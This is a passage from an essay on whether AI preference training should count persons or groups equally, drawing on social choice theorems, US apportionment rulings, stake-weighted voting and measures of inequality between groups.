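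Each quota applies to one attribute and allows a 10 percent deviation from its target. A panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 but no women over 65. Even with this leeway, the largest panel that the 1,394 available raters could fill had 145 members. People who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say" had no quota.

The main drawback of training on a single panel is lost data. The panel excluded 1,249 raters and kept 5,737 of the 57,750 comparisons, about a tenth. The weighted version avoids this by keeping everyone who has some chance of selection. Sana and colleagues did not report results by group, so they do not show what the over-represented raters lost.

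The weighted model's lead over the unweighted one doubled as the language models grew from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The single-panel model had changed more during training than the unweighted model, so the researchers retrained it for fewer steps to see whether this explained its success. Its lead shrank a little, but the order of the models stayed the same. The single-panel model also won 57.6 percent of comparisons against a model trained on 230 raters whom the dataset's creators had marked as representative of the United States. This suggests that the panel's advantage did not come simply from having a more American set of raters, particularly as most of its members were outside the United States.

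### Changing the rule while counting individuals

All the worst-group methods change both the unit they count and the degree of inequality aversion. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) changed only the degree of inequality aversion. They put people in the United Kingdom into small groups and asked them to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on, and a reward model predicted how far each person would agree with each draft. Each group consisted of the people who had to reach agreement and did not represent an ethnic, religious or other identity.

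To choose a draft, the system combined the predicted agreement of the $n$ members, $u_1$ to $u_n$, into

$$W = \left(\frac{u_1^{p} + u_2^{p} + \dots + u_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the degree of inequality aversion. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the average. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it ranks drafts by the product of the members' scores, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit only the most dissenting member matters. Take one draft with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 2, and another with 5, 5, 5 and 4. The average prefers the first, while the product and the minimum prefer the second.

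When people rated the statements selected by the three rules, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement, even though the choice of rule matters in theory. Only one comparison was statistically significant, and its result was the opposite of what the rules were meant to produce. The most dissenting member agreed more with statements chosen for the highest average agreement than with statements chosen to maximize that member's agreement.

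They suggest that maximising the average had already raised the minimum, leaving little for the other rules to add. Another likely reason is prediction error, since the minimum depends on a single predicted score and one bad prediction can change the choice, while errors partly cancel out in an average. The 16 drafts also may not have differed much, because the same model wrote them all from the same opinions.

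In groups of four or five people discussing everyday policy, leaving out someone's opinion had a clearer effect than changing the formula to give some members extra weight. When the researchers secretly withheld some members' opinions from the model, those members were more likely to dissent from the resulting statement.

Aversion to inequality between individuals can still have large effects when preferences conflict more sharply. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from their choices between chatbot responses, then calculated how several rules would affect each annotator. Ordinary RLHF, maximising average welfare and a lottery over annotators all left some annotators worse off than if the AI had picked responses at random.

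They then maximised average welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. This gives person $n$ a weight of $w_n + \eta_n$, where $w_n$ is the ordinary equal weight and $\eta_n$ is positive only for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. So a guarantee for individuals also gives some people more than one vote, even though the formula contains no groups. Average welfare fell as the floor rose, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of annotators.

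## Why count persons equally?

Counting groups equally gives people extra weight for belonging to a small group, whereas a floor under everyone's welfare, like the one Wojtowicz and colleagues tested, gives extra weight to whoever would otherwise do badly. Those who defend counting persons equally object mainly to weight based on group membership, and many accept extra weight for people who are badly off.

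### Equal moral standing

The moral argument starts from normative individualism. *Can social groups be units of normative concern?* (Lyon, 2022) splits this view into two claims. The first is that real human beings are what ultimately matters. Moral questions are important because of people's experience, dignity, suffering and freedom, so pleasing a god or raising a growth statistic can't be the final goal. The second is that every individual has, at least prima facie, equal moral importance, which rules out arbitrary exclusions.

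Equal weights depend on the claim that individuals are equally important. As Lyon notes, someone could believe that only individuals matter and still rank some above others, as ethnic supremacists do.

The earlier example of 1,000 people in groups A, B and C, with 800, 150 and 50 members, shows how equal importance leads to a formula. If a change to the AI raises one person's utility by 0.1 and persons count equally, the aggregate rises by 0.0001 whoever that person is. If groups count equally, it rises by about 0.00004 for a member of A and 0.00067 for a member of C. The member of A could reasonably ask why the same improvement counts a sixteenth as much for them as for a member of C, when the only reason is the size of their groups, which is not a fact about either person.

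The utilitarian slogan for counting persons equally, which John Stuart Mill credited to Jeremy Bentham, is "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one." It applies to welfare, not ballots. A utilitarian would be happy for an AI to do more for someone who stands to gain more, as long as equal gains count equally.

Giving people equal importance is also compatible with inequality aversion. A designer can add up $f(u_i)$ instead of $u_i$, where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $f$ is a curve that flattens as utility rises. If $f$ is the square root, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 counts about 2.4 times as much as raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9. The same curve applies to everyone, so any person's gains count more when they are badly off and less as their situation improves. Lyon also argues that someone who accepts both claims can still evaluate how social groups fare.

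### Anonymity and majority rule

Social choice theorists express equal standing as an axiom called anonymity, which requires that a collective decision not change when people swap preferences. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) proves that, when people choose between two options and may abstain, majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. A rule is neutral if the result flips whenever every voter switches sides. It is positively responsive if added support never hurts an option and one more vote is enough to break a tie in its favour.

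Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side can affect the result. If the numbers are equal, neutrality requires a tie, since switching everyone's vote leaves the numbers unchanged. Positive responsiveness then means that whichever side has an extra vote wins.

Equal group weights break anonymity when groups differ in size. Suppose a large group has five people, a small group has two, and a proposal passes if the average of the two groups' approval rates is above one half. If four members of the large group and nobody in the small group approve, the average is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.40 and the proposal fails. If one approver in the large group then swaps opinions with one opponent in the small group, the average becomes (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 and the proposal passes, although four of the seven people approve both times.

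This would settle the matter if anonymity were the same as equality. May suggested it was, remarking that the condition was more usually called equality. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Equitable Voting Rules*. In their example, nine voters are divided into three counties of three. Each county picks a side by majority, and the side with more counties wins. Voters 1 to 5 support option A and voters 6 to 9 support option B, so A carries the first two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 swap opinions, B carries the second and third counties and wins. Because the swap changes the winner, the rule violates anonymity, even though no voter has a privileged position.

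Bartholdi and colleagues therefore propose a weaker test. A rule is equitable if, for any two voters, the whole electorate can be reshuffled so that one takes the other's place without ever changing the result. A dictatorship fails this test, but the three-county rule passes because voters can trade places within a county and whole counties can trade places with each other.

That weakens May's theorem as an argument against group votes in general, but it doesn't justify one group, one vote for the groups people usually have in mind, such as religions and ethnicities, because they differ in size. When group averages get equal weight, no reshuffling of people can put a member of a group of 800 in the place of a member of a group of 50 without changing some totals. Group votes pass the weaker test only when the groups are the same size, and then averaging over groups gives the same answer as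 averaging over people.

Equitable rules, which give every voter the same role, can still give small coalitions a lot of power. In a vote by counties of equal size, just over half the voters in just over half the counties can win, which is about a quarter of the electorate. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that some equitable rules let coalitions of about $2\sqrt{n}$ people out of $n$ win, or roughly 24,000 in an electorate of 140 million. A stricter test requires every pair of voters to have the same role as every other pair. Under that test, majority rule is the only neutral and positively responsive rule for most large electorates. County votes fail it because two voters in the same county can affect the result together in ways that two voters in different counties can't.

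### Harsanyi's weighted sum

May's theorem concerns ballots between two options. For utilities, the best-known result is one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so that a function $u_i$ represents them. Suppose that the collective preferences satisfy the same axioms, and that whenever everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the collective is too. Then, apart from a constant, the collective utility must be a weighted sum:

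$$W = \sum_i a_i u_i$$

If the collective must also prefer whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes, the weights $a_i$ can all be positive.

Harsanyi's theorem does not require equal weights. One group, one vote is also a weighted sum, so it satisfies all of his conditions. Expected utility theory leaves the scale of each $u_i$ open, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning yet. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves the collective ranking unchanged. To derive equal weights, a designer must add a common scale for comparing different people's utilities and an assumption of impartiality between people. Harsanyi supplied the impartiality by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society, but assuming anonymity would also work.

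The theorem does exclude any rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as the worst-group objective. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond made the standard objection to requiring a weighted sum. Suppose one policy gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and another does the reverse. With equal weights, a weighted sum gives both policies and a coin toss between them the same score. Many people think the coin toss is fairer because it gives both people a chance. Anyone who agrees with Diamond has to reject Harsanyi's axioms for the collective, but can still treat Ann and Ben as equals.

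### Equality among citizens

Democratic theorists care about how a procedure treats people as well as what it produces. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* reports that political theorists widely regard equal weight for each individual's opinion as the defining feature of democracy. The philosopher Thomas Christiano says a majority vote on whether to permit smoking is egalitarian because the procedure is anonymous and neutral. The outcome can't be what makes it egalitarian, since some people get what they want and others don't.

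*Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) summarises Christiano's argument for equal power. People have interests in unavoidably collective matters, and considering those interests equally requires giving each person equal power over those matters. In later work, Christiano adds that people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals. They disagree about what is good for them and tend to be biased towards their own interests, but each can recognise an equal say as equal treatment, even after losing.

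This publicity argument applies well to AI. A participant can check whether a company gave every person a weight of one. If the company instead gave every group a weight of one, the participant would have to accept its list of groups before they could confirm that it treated people fairly.

Charles Beitz, in *Political Equality* (1989), holds that terms of participation are fair if every citizen could reasonably accept them, given their interests in recognition, equitable treatment and responsible public deliberation. Equal votes are a natural way to recognise people as equals, but on this view they need a justification like any other arrangement, and they don't guarantee fair results.

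In the 1960s, American courts faced a choice between counting persons and counting places. Georgia's statewide primaries gave each county a number of unit votes, all of which went to the candidate who won the county. Fulton County, which contains most of Atlanta, had 556,326 people and six unit votes. Echols County had 1,876 people and two unit votes, so by the plaintiff's calculation one resident of Echols had as much influence as 99 residents of Fulton. Georgia amended the system during the lawsuit, which cut the ratio to about 14 to 1, but counties with a third of the population could still outvote the rest.

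In *Gray v. Sanders* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against both versions. Justice Douglas argued that nobody would allow a state to weight men's votes above women's or white votes above Black votes, so a state could not give extra weight to someone's vote for living in a small rural county either. He also noted that making unit votes proportional to population would not be enough, because if a candidate won a county by 6,000 votes to 4,000, the loser's 4,000 votes would still count for nothing.

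A year later the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), extended the principle to state legislatures. In Alabama, Lowndes County had one state senator for 15,417 people, while two other counties shared one for 98,135. Alabama's legislature had proposed giving each of the 67 counties one senator, a pure case of one group, one vote. The Court rejected this as well. It held that economic or other group interests alone could not justify departing from equal population, and that the constitutional system could protect minorities without giving them control of legislatures.

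Both rulings made an exception for the United States Senate. In *Reynolds* the Court explained this as a compromise among sovereign states, which Alabama's counties had never been. This explanation rests more on history than on principle. Justice Harlan, dissenting in *Gray*, argued that one person, one vote had never been universally accepted in England or America, and that a state could rationally protect farming communities from being outvoted by cities.

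These rulings don't bind a company that trains an AI, but such a company could run into a problem that Alabama had. The state constitution required the legislature to redraw the seats every ten years, and for more than sixty years it didn't. Legislators from over-represented counties would have had to vote away their own advantage. If a company gives extra weight to a fixed set of groups and lets the participants decide whether to keep the scheme, those groups could likewise vote to keep their advantage.

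The Court's reasoning also depends on its claim that voters stand in the same relation to their legislature wherever they live. A similar claim about an AI's users is harder to defend, because some decisions about the AI's behaviour affect a few people far more than everybody else.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey base their alternative to equal votes on this kind of difference. They propose that power in any decision should be proportional to individual stakes, meaning how much the options affect each person's interests, not how strongly the person feels about the issue. They accept equal votes in national elections, where stakes are roughly equal, but think equal power becomes disrespectful when people with little to lose can overrule people with a lot to lose.

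Suppose 100 people decide whether an AI should describe every chart in words by default. Ninety speak a majority language and ten speak a minority language. Seven people are blind, six in the larger language group and one in the smaller. The change benefits each blind person by 10 units and harms each of the others by half a unit in wasted time. If each person gets an equal vote, the change loses by 93 to 7. If each language group gets an equal vote, it still loses, with average approval of about 8 percent. If votes are weighted by stakes, it passes with 70 units in favour and 46.5 against. Group votes did not give the blind people the extra weight they needed because they were spread across both groups.

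Brighouse and Fleurbaey support the principle with a theorem. For a choice between options $x$ and $y$, let person $i$'s vote have the weight

$$|f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

where $I_i$ measures how well an option serves $i$'s interests and $f$ is the same kind of flattening curve as before. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, a weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total of $f(I_i)$. Supporters of the winner have more to gain, added together, than its opponents have to lose. The result also rules out voting cycles, in which majorities prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, because totals can be ranked from highest to lowest.

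With no inequality aversion, the rule gives policy X 800 × 0.2 = 160 units of support across groups A, B and C, and policy Y 200 × 0.3 = 60. X leads by 100 units, or 0.1 per person, which equals the gap between the two policies' averages of 0.715 and 0.615. Weighting ballots by stakes is therefore the same as counting everyone's utility equally. The proposal conflicts with one person, one ballot, but is consistent with the moral argument that equal gains should count equally.

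That matters for RLHF, whose comparisons treat a mild preference and a vital interest alike. As a partial remedy, Halpern and colleagues mention that the time an annotator takes to choose can indicate how strong the preference is. But an annotator can strongly prefer one chatbot answer without having a large stake in it.

Members of a group can deserve extra weight on a particular issue because they have more at stake. For example, followers of a small religion probably have more at stake than others do in how an AI discusses it. But each group's total weight should then be its size times its members' average stake. In the worked example, A and C would deserve equal totals only if the average member of C had 16 times as much at stake as the average member of A. That could be true of some questions about C's own rituals, but a standing rule of one group, one vote would be right only if it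 were true of every question, which is very unlikely.

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) also defend weighting votes by how much a decision affects each person, on grounds of personal autonomy. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to one person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. Equal votes defeat all three proposals, whereas weighted votes pass them all, so each person gets their way on the matter that most affects their life. For an AI, the same reasoning supports letting users control things that mainly concern themselves, such as how bluntly it speaks to them, rather than deciding these by any collective vote.

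The main alternative to Angell and Huseby's view comes from Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power and let each person divide it among the decisions that affect them. People would be equal overall but could concentrate their votes on what matters to them. Goodin and Tanasoca object to purely proportional votes because people with more property would get more of them. Angell and Huseby reply that money is only one kind of interest and that autonomy matters more to those who have little of it, but they concede that some rich people would end up with more total influence than some poor people.

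Measurement is the bigger problem for a company. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that stakes have to come from a general theory of justice, and people disagree about such theories. If a company asked participants to report their own stakes, they would have a reason to exaggerate. If it estimated the stakes itself, it would be deciding how much each person's life is affected, often with an interest in the answer. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also consider whether to give more votes to people with better moral judgment. They accept unequal weights only if the difference can be measured in a publicly defensible way, and otherwise treat adults above a basic threshold equally. The same standard seems right for stakes, with equal weights by default and exceptions for decisions where nearly everyone can see that some people have more at stake, as blind users do in how an AI describes charts.

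### Who has to be in the count

All of these arguments assume a known population, which AI companies don't have. Halpern and colleagues define the usual goal as the average utility of a randomly drawn member of a target population. This counts each member equally but leaves open who the members are. AI companies hear from only a small sample of annotators and rely on the reward model to generalise to a much wider set of users.

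Other writers on AI have likewise usually started from individuals. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), wants machines to serve the preferences of individual people and uses Harsanyi's theorem to discuss how a machine could act for many of them. Seth Baum, in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), argues that designers can't leave it to the AI to work out whose views have standing and how to measure and combine them, so they must decide these questions themselves. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), also treat the choice of who gives feedback as part of the problem. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, which a simple tally of persons or groups might not produce.

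*Who is the public?* (Dai 2026), written after a workshop on public feedback for AI, compares several possible publics. One is users, whose conversations show how people use a product but not why, or what happened afterwards. Another is people who answer surveys and take part in paid studies. Typical academic studies pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and workshop attendees were unsure how this affects who signs up. A third is anyone who chooses to report a problem. The choice of public can change the result. In polls presented at the workshop, AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

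To count persons equally, a company with users worldwide would first have to include people who don't use its product but are affected by it, such as job applicants whose applications an AI screens. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle supports this because it gives some power to everyone with a stake. Normative individualism does too, since being a customer doesn't make anyone more important.

The company would then need a sample in which everyone has a known chance of inclusion, or weights that correct for unequal chances. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's exercise lived in the United States. Each US participant would need a weight of about 0.12, and everyone else about 1.44. This correction makes the estimates less precise. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 participants weighted this way provide about as much information as 720 drawn with equal chances.

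Weighting can't correct for people who were left out of a sample altogether, because they gave no answers to weight. OpenAI's exercise excluded people who couldn't read English or who lived outside the 19 countries it covered. To count them, a company would have to recruit in their languages and reach people with poor internet access, which costs more per answer than recruiting another American.

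A company might instead hold a separate vote in each country and then combine the national results. In such a system, giving individuals equal influence doesn't always mean weighting countries in proportion to their populations. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, find that weights should be proportional to the square root of population if people's preferences are independent and similarly distributed everywhere. The intuition is that when a large electorate votes more or less at random, quadrupling its size only halves one voter's chance of tipping the result. India, with about fifty times Australia's population, would then get about seven times its weight. Square-root weighting is the $\tau = 0.5$ setting of the dial from the first section, and here it follows from the principle of one person, one vote.

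Kurz, Maaser and Napel point out, however, that the square-root result is fragile. If opinion divides along national lines, equal influence soon requires weights proportional to population. National opinions do differ on religion, sexuality and free speech, the subjects where a company most needs public input, so proportional weights are safer there.

Some people with a stake can't take part. Lyon includes future people among the individuals who matter, and children will live with today's AI systems longer than the adults who answer surveys about those systems. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest appointing trustees for people who can't represent themselves. On major political questions, they would spread children's representation across the whole electorate instead of giving parents extra votes, because parents have no special insight into what will serve their children's political interests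 decades from now.

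## Do inequalities between groups call for group votes?

Giving every person an equal say does not remove the inequalities between them. In many countries, members of one ethnic or religious group earn less, spend fewer years at school and hold fewer public offices than members of other groups. The development economist Frances Stewart calls such gaps between social groups horizontal inequalities, in contrast to vertical inequalities between individuals. One could argue that if an injustice is between groups, an AI trained on people's preferences should give each group the same weight.

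### Why gaps between groups matter

In *Monitoring and measuring horizontal inequalities*, Stewart, Brown and Mancini (2010) describe three conditions that make a group's position especially important to its members. The group may have tight boundaries that make it hard to leave. Outsiders may treat members differently, as the apartheid state treated black South Africans from birth to death. Or members may see the group as part of who they are, so its standing affects their own well-being.

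Disadvantage can also outlast discrimination. People mix mostly within their own group, so a child in a poor group tends to have parents with less schooling and friends with fewer useful contacts. And some policies fail unless they address the group's position. For example, building more schools won't get every girl into a classroom if parents object to educating girls.

Stewart and colleagues say that perhaps the most important reason to worry about inequality between groups is that it can lead to violent conflict. Political exclusion gives a group's leaders a motive to rebel, and economic inequality leads other members to follow them. In the Nigerian city of Calabar, the elites of two groups thought that a third group got more political appointments and business opportunities. But most ordinary people saw no unfairness in jobs and amenities, and no conflict followed. In nearby Warri, where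 both elites and ordinary people perceived inequality, violence has broken out repeatedly.

Experiments with 6,200 people from disadvantaged groups in India, South Africa and the United States found only limited evidence that they consider inequality between groups more unfair than inequality between individuals.

Inequality among individuals is a poor guide to inequality between groups. Across 88 religiously diverse districts of Indonesia, measures of the two kinds of inequality in years of schooling correlated at only 0.36 to 0.54. A company that looks only at how satisfaction with its AI varies from user to user could likewise miss that most of the dissatisfied users belong to one religion.

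### Comparing individuals and comparing groups

The philosopher Larry Temkin objects to inequality because he thinks it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Temkin (2001) argues in *Inequality* that this complaint belongs to individuals, and that the worst-off person has the strongest one. He considers transfers between Black and white people in a society where white people are better off on average. He thinks an egalitarian should favour a transfer from a well-off white person to a badly off Black person, and also one from a well-off Black person to a badly off white person. A transfer from a badly off white person to a well-off Black person would narrow the gap between the group averages, but Temkin would oppose it unless it had indirect long-term benefits.

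The political theorist Iris Marion Young defended group comparisons in *Equality of Whom?* (2001). She agreed that groups matter morally only through their effects on individuals. But she argued that comparing groups can show that the inequality measured by comparing individuals has a social cause.

Young, in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, uses the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage to explain why inequality between groups can be hard to see in individual cases. Someone who examines one wire at a time can't see why the bird doesn't fly around it, because the wires confine the bird only in combination. Women's disadvantage at work is similar. Good jobs require full-time availability all year, families expect women to do most of the unpaid care, and women who earn less than their partners have a financial reason to be the ones who cut their hours. In a single household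 this looks like a private decision, and the pattern becomes visible only when we compare women's lives with men's.

Temkin and Young disagree less than it first appears. Temkin imagines two societies in which the same small share of people is well off. In the first, the well-off are a hereditary aristocracy, and in the second, every child has an equal chance of becoming well off. He prefers the second because he values equality of opportunity as well as equality of welfare. Young would object to the first for much the same reason, though she would describe the problem as a relation between classes. Temkin also accepts that a response to discrimination may have to focus on groups for practical and political reasons.

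It is still disputed whether a gap between groups could be bad even if no inequality between individuals were regrettable. In *My Choice, Our Choice*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the view that it could.

Lyon explains when it makes sense to evaluate groups even though only individuals ultimately matter. He imagines a society where people with surnames from A to M are, by coincidence, much richer than people with surnames from N to Z, many of whom live in severe poverty. Something is wrong in this society, but nobody would campaign for justice for people with surnames from N to Z as a group. The poor have a complaint as individuals, and their surnames are irrelevant to it.

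Caste and race are different because membership helps cause the disadvantage. Lyon therefore counts a group as relevant to social justice if membership is part of the causal explanation of how its members fare and people acting together could change that. Statistics alone can't establish this. If an AI gives worse answers to people with surnames from N to Z, a developer would first have to find out whether surnames are a proxy for something such as language or national origin.

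Lyon also explains that evaluating individuals one by one can overlook people who later join a group. Suppose labour inspectors visit a factory, conclude that its workers have too little power, and propose a law to give workers a say in how their firms are run. Before the law takes effect, two of the factory's owners lose their positions and become workers elsewhere, so the law benefits them too. This fits the inspectors' aim, which was to help workers, whoever they might turn out to be. Decisions about an AI likewise affect people who haven't yet joined a group or been born into it, and no survey could list them.

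A critic could call this concern for individuals whose names we don't yet know. Lyon replies that concern for whoever occupies a social position is the same as concern for the group. On either description, the argument doesn't support giving groups equal weight. If each future worker has a claim to fair treatment, a group of ten million workers has a thousand times as many claims as a group of ten thousand.

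### Measuring the gap

Stewart and colleagues, who have done much of the work on how to measure horizontal inequality, recommend measures that take account of group size. One is the group coefficient of variation:

$$\text{GCOV} = \frac{1}{\bar y}\sqrt{\sum_r p_r\,(\bar y_r - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $\bar y_r$ is the average income of group $r$, $p_r$ is its share of the population, and $\bar y$ is the average income of the whole population. The formula gives the typical distance between group averages and the overall average, as a fraction of the overall average. An unweighted version replaces $p_r$ with $1/R$, where $R$ is the number of groups, so every group counts the same. Stewart and colleagues prefer population weights because the same gap affects far more people when it involves a large group.

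In South Africa, the unweighted measure of income inequality between racial groups rose from 1975 to 2000, while the weighted one fell. Stewart and colleagues consider the rise counterintuitive, since the ratio of white to black incomes was falling, and they attribute it to population change. The poorest group's share of the population was increasing, which held down the national average, so average income grew faster within each of the four racial groups than in the country as a whole.

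An invented example with two groups shows how this can happen:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Richer group's share of the population | 20% | 10% |
| Average income, richer group | 100 | 110 |
| Average income, poorer group | 10 | 15 |
| Average income, whole population | 28 | 24.5 |
| GCOV with population weights | 1.29 | 1.16 |
| GCOV without population weights | 1.87 | 2.48 |

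Both groups have become richer, and the ratio between their incomes has fallen from 10 to about 7. But the overall average has dropped, so the richer group's income has risen from 3.6 to 4.5 times the average. The unweighted measure gives the richer group's distance from the average half the total weight, although that group is only a tenth of the population.

This example is weaker evidence against counting groups than it might seem, because the reversal comes from mixing two ways of counting. The unweighted measure counts each group once when it averages the distances, but it measures those distances from an average that counts each person once. If the example also used the plain average of the two group incomes, the measure would fall from 0.82 to 0.76. Stewart and colleagues have a better argument for population weights, based on the number of people affected.

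Their measures are also meant to describe inequality, and they deliberately exclude indices with built-in inequality aversion. A developer therefore can't infer from a large gap how to weight people's preferences, even if the measure is right to count each group once.

### World inequality

Economists face the same choice when they compare countries. Milanovic (2006), in *Global Income Inequality*, distinguishes three concepts:

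| Concept | What it compares | How much China counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Countries' average incomes, each country counted once | The same as Luxembourg |
| 2 | Countries' average incomes, weighted by population | In proportion to its people, all assigned the same income |
| 3 | The incomes of individuals across the world | In proportion to its people, each with their own income |

Milanovic's 2005 book *Worlds Apart* shows that Concept 1 inequality rose in the last two decades of the twentieth century, as many poor and middle-income countries in Africa, Latin America and eastern Europe fell further behind the rich ones. Concept 2 inequality fell over the same period, mainly because China was growing quickly. China had more than a fifth of the world's people but less than 1 percent of the weight in Concept 1, where it was one country among well over a hundred.

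Concept 3 gives the fullest picture of how people fare. In *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020*, Milanovic (2024) estimates that the Gini coefficient for the world's individuals, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 50 in 1820 to about 70 in the late twentieth century, then fell to 60 by 2018. The recent fall was driven by a decline in population-weighted inequality between countries, while inequality rose within many large countries, including China, India and the United States.

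Concept 1 is still useful for some questions. An economist studying whether poor countries tend to catch up with rich ones can treat each country's history as one observation. Similarly, an engineer might count each language community once to find out whether a training method tends to fail small communities. But to find out how many people the AI serves badly, or how badly it serves them, the engineer has to count people.

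### Small groups and disadvantaged groups

Equal group votes benefit small groups, but these are not always the disadvantaged ones. In South Africa, the disadvantaged group was the majority. In the 1996 census, the first after apartheid, about 77 percent of the population identified as African or black, 11 percent as white, 9 percent as Coloured (the official term for people of mixed ancestry) and a little under 3 percent as Indian. If each of these four groups had one vote, the black majority would have a quarter of the total weight. A white person would have seven times the weight of a black person, and an Indian person nearly thirty times.

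Giving priority to people who are badly off has the opposite effect. If we apply the square-root curve from the discussion of inequality aversion to income, and assume that the average white person has ten times the income of the average black person, a small gain for the black person counts about 3.2 times as much as the same gain for the white person, whereas with equal group votes it counts only a seventh as much.

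South Africa's 1983 constitution gave white, Coloured and Indian people separate chambers of parliament, with 178, 85 and 45 members respectively. The black majority had no chamber. Each chamber dealt with its own group's affairs, and all three considered general legislation. But white members held 50 of the 88 places in the college that elected the president, and if the chambers disagreed, the president could refer a bill to a council in which the governing party had a majority. Whoever drew up the list of groups could therefore exclude most of the population before anyone decided how much weight each group should get.

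The idea of equal group votes came up again in the negotiations that ended apartheid. In 1991 the governing National Party proposed a presidency shared by the leaders of the largest parties, who would decide by consensus. It also proposed an upper house in which every party with enough support in a region would get the same number of that region's seats. This plan replaced races with parties, but it would still have given small groups as much power as large ones. The African National Congress opposed minority vetoes, and the interim constitution of 1993 instead entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to cabinet posts in proportion to its seats.

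Small groups may deserve special concern when they are also badly off. Temkin compares societies in which a few people, half the people or nearly all the people are badly off. In some ways inequality seems worst when only a few are, because they bear the whole burden and the others could end it with little sacrifice. A bully who picks on a handful of people seems especially unfair for this reason. But Temkin finds other intuitions equally plausible. When he asks audiences to name the worst periods of inequality in history, they often name medieval Europe, which they picture as a few nobles living in luxury among a mass of struggling peasants. Neither intuition supports giving extra weight to the nobles, who would gain most if the two classes had equal votes.

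### Inequality inside a group

Equalising group averages can also make overall inequality worse. For any set of utilities, the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2 = \sum_g p_g\,(\bar u_g - \bar u)^2 + \sum_g p_g V_g$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $\bar u$ is the average over everyone, and $V_g$ is the variance within group $g$. The between-group part is the quantity under the square root in the GCOV, with utility in place of income.

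In the worked example where group A's average under policy Y hid 200 people with a utility of zero, the variances are:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Within groups | 0 | 0.096 |
| Total | 0.029 | 0.097 |

Moving from X to Y removes about 96 percent of the inequality between groups and more than triples the total, yet equal group votes choose Y.

In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018), Till Speicher and colleagues applied a similar decomposition to algorithms. They scored each person's benefit from a classifier's decision as 2 for an undeserved favourable decision, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an undeserved unfavourable one. They then split the inequality in these benefits into parts between and within groups, and showed that reducing inequality between groups could increase inequality within them enough to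 raise the total. The classifiers are out of date, but the arithmetic still holds. It shows only that this can happen, so a developer has to check each case.

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell (2023) point out in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods for closing gaps between groups work by making the better-served group worse off, sometimes without helping anyone. They recommend setting minimum standards and raising performance for groups that fall below them.

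Averages can hide similar differences in real populations. Between 1996 and 2001, the gap between average black and white incomes in South Africa narrowed, as did the gap between rich black and rich white people, but the gap between poor black and poor white people widened. Stewart and colleagues therefore recommend comparing groups at several points in the income distribution. They also warn against judging the severity of group inequality by its share of total inequality, which is usually small. That share shrinks when people within each group become more unequal, even if the gap between the groups stays the same.

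### Monitoring and priority for the disadvantaged

Stewart's reasons for concern strongly support reporting how well an AI serves each group. A single measure of horizontal inequality is useful for comparisons across countries and over time, but for policy within a country, Deere, Kanbur and Stewart think that comparing each group with the national average is often sufficient. A developer could likewise compare each group's satisfaction or error rate with the overall average, and could also report results for the worst-served tenth of each group, which the group's average can hide.

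Monitoring small groups requires extra recruitment. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about 50 from a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, so the group's approval rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Recruiting 400 of its members would cut the margin to about 5 points. The developer could then weight the answers by population in the overall result, as Anthropic did after over-sampling small states.

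Young offers another reason to recruit widely. People in different social positions know different things about how their society works, and hearing from them helps correct the biases of dominant groups. A disabled user may know about a failure that no other participant has encountered. Young's argument supports including enough people from each position for the developer to learn what they know, but it doesn't determine how much weight their preferences should have when the developer aggregates them.

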